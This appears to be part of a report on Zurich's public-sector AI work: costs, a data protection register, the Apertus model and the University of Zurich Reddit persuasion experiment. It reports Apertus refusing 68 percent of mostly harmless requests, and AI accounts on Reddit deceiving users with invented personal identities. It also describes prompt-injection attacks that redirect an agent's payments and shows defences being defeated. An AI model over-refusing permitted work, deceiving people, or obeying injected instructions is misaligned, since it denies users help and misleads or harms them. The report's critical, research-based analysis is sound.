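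The platform will host general assistants for all staff, specialised applications for individual offices, reusable software components and a laboratory where the administration can test its own projects. This laboratory is separate from the Innovation Sandbox. Because the Office for Informatics will run the platform itself, staff should be able to use AI with sensitive data, which the 2023 guidance does not allow with public online tools. The canton may still add cloud services where the law permits.

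The first two tools due to move to the platform are TranscriboZH, which turns recordings into text, and KlartextZH, which rewrites official language in simpler terms. The Statistical Office developed both, and about 1,000 employees have access to the pilot versions. They are good candidates because many offices need them and users can compare the output with the original. Mistakes can still matter, for instance if a simplified letter leaves out a condition or deadline.

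The project costs CHF 2.77 million, mostly for the platform, and CHF 3.87 million a year to run from 2027. Neither figure includes the canton's own staff. The Government Council also created 24.5 posts, which will cost another CHF 4.29 million a year. This brings the total running cost to about CHF 8.2 million a year, more than twice the published figure and roughly eleven times the average yearly cost of the programme for start-ups, smaller firms and the sandbox.

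The Government Council argued that a modern administration depends on AI, and so classed the spending as "bound", meaning that existing law already requires it. It could therefore approve the money itself. The 2026 budget included only CHF 300,000 of the project money, and the offices are supposed to offset the rest where they can.

To measure results, the canton will report on the project every quarter and assess the administration's "AI maturity" about once a year. A maturity score can show whether offices have the skills and systems to use AI, but not whether a transcription tool saves time. The Statistical Office could measure this by timing pilot users on the same task with and without the tool before everyone has access.

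On 27 May 2026 Zurich also decided to join seven eastern Swiss cantons, including St. Gallen and Thurgau, in an agreement on AI in public administration. Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich's *Verwaltungsvereinbarung zur Zusammenarbeit der Ostschweizer-Kantone im Bereich Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) lists shared standards, exchange of experience and joint projects among the aims. Participating cantons split a quarter of a project's cost equally and the rest by population. Zurich, as an associate member, would therefore pay the largest share of any project it joins, but it need not join any. Shared software will work best for tasks that are similar everywhere, such as transcription. The Canton of Zurich found in its work on building permits that differences in local rules and procedures hold back automation even within one canton.

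### The register and the revised data protection law

The register began as a 2022 postulate, a parliamentary request that the government list the AI the administration uses. The government put the idea into its full revision of the IDG, the cantonal data protection act. The Cantonal Council passed the revised act on 23 March 2026 by 153 votes to 24.

Section 14 requires every public body to disclose the algorithmic decision systems it uses if they can affect fundamental rights. These systems make decisions automatically or influence them. According to the legal commentary site datenrecht.ch, the threshold is deliberately low, since a possible violation of fundamental rights is enough. The definition covers software with fixed rules as well as machine learning. The if-then rules in the building permit prototype, for example, would not be exempt from the register just because they involve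 no AI model. This is sensible, because a wrong decision is no less harmful to the person who receives it when a simple rule caused it.

The act contains other duties and permissions that may matter more in daily work:

- An office that collects personal data must tell people that it may use an algorithmic decision system. Anyone who later asks to see their data must learn whether such a system processed them.
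- An office must assess the effects on fundamental rights whenever it uses such a system. It may combine this with the data protection assessment.
- Profiling, the automated analysis of a person's key characteristics or likely development, needs a basis in an act of parliament.
- In pilot trials, public bodies may process sensitive personal data for up to five years without such a basis, if the Government Council or the municipal executive approves.
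- Explicit consent becomes a valid basis for processing sensitive data.

Either of the last two might have allowed the sandbox team to test MPAssist's medical documentation software in a public hospital, which the team could not do under the old act.

A separate ordinance will govern the register. Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich's *Verordnung über die Information und den Datenschutz (Totalrevision)* (2026), the decision of 15 April that opened the consultation, states that section 2 of the draft specifies who keeps the register and section 3 what an entry contains. The decision does not list the required details. They can be judged against Loi and colleagues' proposal, which lists the system's purpose, the underlying model, who developed it and who uses it, and the results of the impact assessment. The assessment results are the most valuable item to outsiders. Without them, residents can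 learn from an entry that software influences a decision, but not what could go wrong or what the office has done about it.

After the vote, datenrecht.ch wrote that no date had been set for the act to take effect, and that mid-2027 was likely because the canton first had to complete the ordinances. The 2007 act applies until then. Municipalities should use this time to prepare, because the register rules bind them too. SynerKI's services are for the cantonal administration, so a small municipality must meet the disclosure duty without the advisers who help cantonal offices. Many will also have bought their software and may need the supplier's help to describe how it works.

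### Whether existing law is enough

The Government Council set out its general position in March 2025, in Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich's *Risiken der Künstlichen Intelligenz [KI] im Kanton Zürich* (2025). Jonas Erni, a member of the Cantonal Council, had submitted a list of questions written entirely by AI. The Government Council doubted that this was in the spirit of the law on parliament, but answered the questions without using AI. It argued that existing law applies to AI. Offices must respect fundamental rights and the ban on discrimination, assess the risks to personal data and submit certain projects to the data protection officer. It saw no need for a separate AI regulator, because the existing supervisory bodies had proved sufficient so far.

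This argument has considerable merit. A ban on discrimination covers a biased algorithm as well as a biased official, and a new regulator would duplicate some of the data protection officer's work. But "so far" refers to a period when the canton regularly used only a handful of tools, most of them far removed from decisions about individuals, so supervisors have had little to do. SynerKI should increase the number of applications considerably, and from 2027 it pays for two posts at the cantonal police, whose work affects fundamental rights more often than an archive's does.

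AlgorithmWatch argues for firmer rules because people cannot choose another tax office or police force the way they can leave a company whose software they distrust. Loi and colleagues conclude that authorities should have to show how they use such systems, and that researchers and journalists need access to the information to check it. Soon after the study, in 2021, Nicola Yuste and other members of the Cantonal Council asked the Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich whether researchers and civil society would get access to information about these systems and their data.

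The revised IDG meets much of this demand by making both the assessment and the register compulsory, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the old law was sufficient. It falls short of AlgorithmWatch's proposal in one important respect, because the register covers only systems that can affect fundamental rights. The narrower scope is defensible, since a complete list would include a lot of harmless software. But each office decides whether its own system belongs in the register, and outsiders can't easily notice a missing entry.

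A 2025 parliamentary postulate calls on the government to develop a governance framework for AI in the canton. The Government Council agreed in December 2025 to accept it, and the Cantonal Council referred it on 23 February 2026, so the government must now report to parliament. The government regards SynerKI as an important foundation for its response. SynerKI settles who coordinates, advises and sets standards, but it leaves the State Chancellery to both promote AI and run the register. The report could address the conflict between these two roles without creating a new authority. Under SynerKI the Chancellery also keeps an internal list of AI uses in the administration, and the data protection officer could compare that list with the public register once a year and ask about the gaps.

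## University research: an open model, AI security and the Reddit experiment

Under SynerKI, the canton plans to run AI on its own servers, which requires a model it can download. ETH Zurich has helped build one that anyone can inspect, including its training data. In a project that went much worse, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on the discussion site Reddit without telling the people they were trying to persuade.

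### The ETH AI Center and the Swiss AI Initiative

The ETH AI Center brings together more than 110 professorships from all 16 of the university's departments and five research groups from the universities of Zurich and St. Gallen, according to an ETH Zurich job advertisement. ETH Zurich Foundation's *Künstliche Intelligenz* describes fellowships for doctoral students and postdocs as one of the centre's main pillars. Each postdoctoral fellow has two supervisors from different fields with equal say, so a project has to convince, for example, both a computer scientist and an architect. The centre also works with companies and has a seat on the sandbox's steering committee.

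The centre and its counterpart at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, lead the Swiss AI Initiative, which develops large AI models in the open. It began in December 2023 with CHF 20 million from the ETH Domain, the group of federal universities and research institutes. It also received over 10 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano. ETH and EPFL have equal votes on the committee that allocates these resources, and researchers apply for computing time in regular calls. The third call allocated 8.5 million GPU-hours, according to EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative*. The initial funding and the supercomputer are federal, so the canton benefits from the initiative but doesn't control it.

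### What "fully open" means

The initiative's main product is Apertus, a language model whose name is Latin for "open". The first version came out in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 1,811 languages, and about 40 percent of the data was not in English (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). The main run for the larger model used about 6 million GPU-hours on up to 4,096 chips and an estimated 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

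Many companies release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download but whose training data stay secret. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) defines a fully open model as one whose parameters, data, code, training recipes and values are all public. The values are a charter of principles for the model's behaviour. A user who disagrees with a principle can see what to change and retrain the model.

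Because the data are public, outsiders can also check how the team chose them. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. The team collected these files in January 2025 and removed sites that had opted out by then from all the data, going back to 2013. This removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the multilingual ones. However, the team checked only the two million or so largest domains and treated a site as usable if it could not find the file.

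The privacy filter was also fairly narrow. It replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers, but it could let through a named person's life story. As a second safeguard, the team left about 2 percent of tokens out of the training objective. The software chose each omitted token based on the 50 tokens before it, so the same tokens were left out each time a passage was repeated, and the model never learned to complete the whole passage word for word. In tests, this suppressed verbatim recall even of texts that the model had seen 128 times.

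Apertus 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. The team trained the original small model on 4 trillion more tokens and the large one on 2 trillion more. The new version accepts images and audio, can reason step by step before it answers, and handles texts four times as long. The logged training runs used about 2 million GPU-hours, but the project was allocated 9 million in total. The second figure is the better basis for budgeting a similar model, because experiments and later training stages require much more computing time on top of the main run.

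### How good Apertus is

Xu and colleagues compared the 70-billion-parameter model with other open models, including OLMo 3.1 and Qwen3.5. OLMo 3.1, from the American institute AI2, is also fully open and has 32 billion parameters. Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is open-weight and has 27 billion. The scores are percentages, measured with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | OLMo 3.1 | Qwen3.5 |
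|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 89.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 88.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 27.8 | 52.9 | 65.3 | 74.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 96.2 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 74.3 |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, but both rivals beat it at mathematics and programming with less than half the parameters. Qwen3.5 even outperforms it on knowledge of Switzerland. The small Apertus model does better against models of similar size, and was the best of all the models compared at following instructions.

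The large model is weak on facts, giving false answers about 60 percent of the time on a test of short factual questions, up from 54 percent for its predecessor. After the final training stages, it also refused 68 percent of a set of mostly harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 3 percent before. Some of those requests should be refused, so the increase is more informative than the 68 percent figure itself.

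Users' experience fits these results. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that the canton of Ticino chose Apertus to translate administrative documents, a task that suits its strength in languages. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested the model in ZüriCityGPT, a search tool that answers residents' questions. Liip found version 1.5 more useful than the first, but too many of its statements still lacked support in the sources, and the agency has not used Apertus for a client. The model had passed four million downloads by September 2026, but the project's community lead knows of 70 or more outside deployments, which are a better measure of use.

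Ibrahim (2025) found in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* that Apertus, though open, reproduces biases of the large commercial systems. Its openness does make it easier for researchers to trace where a bias comes from.

A public office might prefer Apertus because it can check what went into the model and because Swiss public institutions maintain it. Confidentiality alone is no reason to prefer Apertus, since the office can run Qwen3.5 on its own servers too. Whether these advantages are worth a loss in quality depends on the task. The canton could find out by running both models on the same letters in KlartextZH, its tool for simplifying official language.

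Apertus 2.0 is planned, but sources differ on when it will appear. Ibrahim reports that the official roadmap puts it in 2027. In *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), Public AI, which offers the model internationally, promised it in "months, not years". In autumn 2026 the project's website still presented version 1.5 as the latest.

### Attacks on AI agents

Anyone can retrain an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests, so Xu and colleagues also tested versions whose refusals they had removed. They regard the models' limited abilities, rather than their safety training, as the main defence against malicious use, though that defence will weaken with each more capable version.

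The team did not design Apertus 1.5 to work as an agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a bank account. Florian Tramèr's group at ETH studies a security problem particular to agents. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a message, and the agent that reads it cannot reliably tell them from its user's instructions.

To measure the problem, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo*, a set of simulated workplaces with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. In a typical test, an agent has to pay a bill, but a document it reads contains an instruction to send money to someone else. The models of the time solved fewer than 66 percent of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks on the best agents succeeded in under 25 percent of cases, and a filter for injected instructions cut this to 8 percent.

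Filters can miss things, so Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), a team from Google and ETH, tried a different approach in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Their system, CaMeL, separates planning from reading:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, such as an address. It has no access to tools.
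3. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any action that breaks a security rule.

An instruction hidden in an email therefore cannot add a step to the plan. CaMeL solved 77 percent of the AgentDojo tasks with this protection, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected system. The drop is modest, but somebody has to write the security rules, and an attacker can still make the second model produce a false summary.

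A later study makes the filter's 8 percent less reassuring. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including Tramèr, attacked 12 published defences and adapted their methods to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. One current sandbox project uses AI agents to check applications for public services, and an applicant could hide an instruction in an uploaded document. The project team should ask someone who knows exactly how the system's defences work to attack it.

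### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Other ETH research showed that language models can infer personal traits from what people write online. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues from Martin Vechev's group tested models on real Reddit profiles. The best model inferred traits such as location, income and sex with up to 85 percent accuracy. A year later, researchers at the University of Zurich used this ability to try to change people's minds.

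They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers replied to posts from accounts that did not reveal the use of AI. Their anonymous summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes the procedure:

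1. A model filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The software assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balanced by topic and readability. In the "generic" condition, the models saw only the post. In the "personalised" condition, they also received the author's traits. In the "community aligned" condition, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.
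3. For the personalised condition, another model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. The models wrote 16 draft replies.
5. A model compared the drafts in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left.
6. A researcher checked the comment for harmful content, and the account posted it, typically about 15 minutes after the original post.

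The researchers commented on 1,061 posts. They discarded those that were later deleted, which left 478.

| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2–3% |

### How far the numbers can be trusted

The researchers concluded that AI can be highly persuasive in real discussions. The size of the gap supports this conclusion, but several features of the study make the true size of the effect hard to estimate.

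The most obvious worry is the 583 discarded posts, 55 percent of the total. People who deleted their posts may have been annoyed by the replies, while those who kept them may be more generous with deltas. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI comments earned roughly 70 deltas. Even if none of the deleted posts would have produced one, that is 6.6 percent of all 1,061 posts, still more than twice the human rate. The deletions could therefore explain a good part of the difference, but not all of it.

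The comparison with humans is also uneven, because most people do not write 16 drafts and pick the best, and the 3 percent includes careless comments. A fairer comparison is with experts, meaning active users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The personalised comments did better than about 98 percent of them, an impressive result that still contradicts the summary's claim that the AI surpassed all known human benchmarks. The result held when the researchers controlled for how quickly a comment appeared.

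A delta is also a public gesture. It can mean that someone has given up an opinion, or only that they found one point interesting and wanted to be polite. Nobody asked the posters in private what they believed before and after, or whether any change lasted. Some of the AI accounts also claimed personal experiences they did not have. The summary gives no separate success rate for these comments, so readers cannot tell how much of the effect came from the arguments and how much from the invented experiences.

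Personalisation made no clear difference. With about 160 posts per group, the true effect could be anything from 7 percentage points worse to 10 points better than the generic condition, so the study doesn't show that personalisation is useless. The researchers profiled people's ethnicity and politics in a study too small to detect a modest benefit. The weaker result for the community-aligned comments is also hard to interpret, because they came from a single model and the others from a mix of three.

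### The ethics review and what followed

An ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the project in April 2024. According to the university's later statement, the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But its assessments were only recommendations, and the researchers were responsible for the study. They then broke the community's rule against AI-generated comments and did not inform its users until the experiment was over. In their summary, they nevertheless wrote that the committee had approved the study.

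The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* lists some of the identities the accounts had assumed: a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A researcher had checked every comment for harm, so the team either didn't notice these false identities or didn't consider them harmful. In the prompt for inferring personal traits, the researchers had also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. The moderators added that the team had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

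The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but defended the study. They argued that disclosure would have made it unfeasible, that users of this forum ask for arguments against their views, and that the subject was important enough to justify the breach. Their defence has some merit, because people who know they are talking to a machine may respond differently, and governments need to know what covert AI accounts can do.

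The critics' case is stronger, though. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University pointed to the damage to the forum, which depends on people believing they are arguing with other people. The moderators noted that they had often helped researchers who asked first. Even if the researchers could not warn each user, they could have asked the moderators. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on the forum's users. Such a copy cannot show how a real person would react to a new comment, but it could have answered some of the questions without deceiving anyone.

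The university first gave the lead researcher a formal warning and declined to stop publication. Its ethics commission considered the insights important and the risks, such as trauma, minimal. The commission had assessed harm to individuals but not the loss of trust that Gilbert described. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish, and the university said its committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. The summary was already circulating by then, and its percentages remain available without the full paper that others would need to examine them.

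### What a reviewer should require

A committee that receives a similar proposal should settle the following before the first comment goes online:

1. **Permission from the forum.** The researchers should have written consent from the moderators and comply with the platform's terms. If the moderators refuse, the team can recruit volunteers or set up its own forum. Volunteers may behave less naturally, but they have a choice.
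2. **Binding conditions.** The university should make the start of the study depend on them. Advice that researchers may ignore protects nobody.
3. **The actual prompts and sample comments.** A reviewer who had read them could have caught both the false statement about consent and the invented identities.
4. **A new review after every major change.** Adding personal profiles to a study changes its risks, even if the research question stays the same.
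5. **A reason for each inferred trait.** Ethnicity and political orientation are sensitive data, so the team also needs a data protection assessment. It should show that the sample is large enough to detect the effect for which it wants to profile people.
6. **A better measure of persuasion.** The team should ask participants privately about their views before the discussion and again some weeks later, have people write replies to comparable posts, and decide in advance how to count deleted ones.
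7. **A plan for telling participants.** It should set a date, let people withdraw their data and name someone outside the team who can stop the study early.
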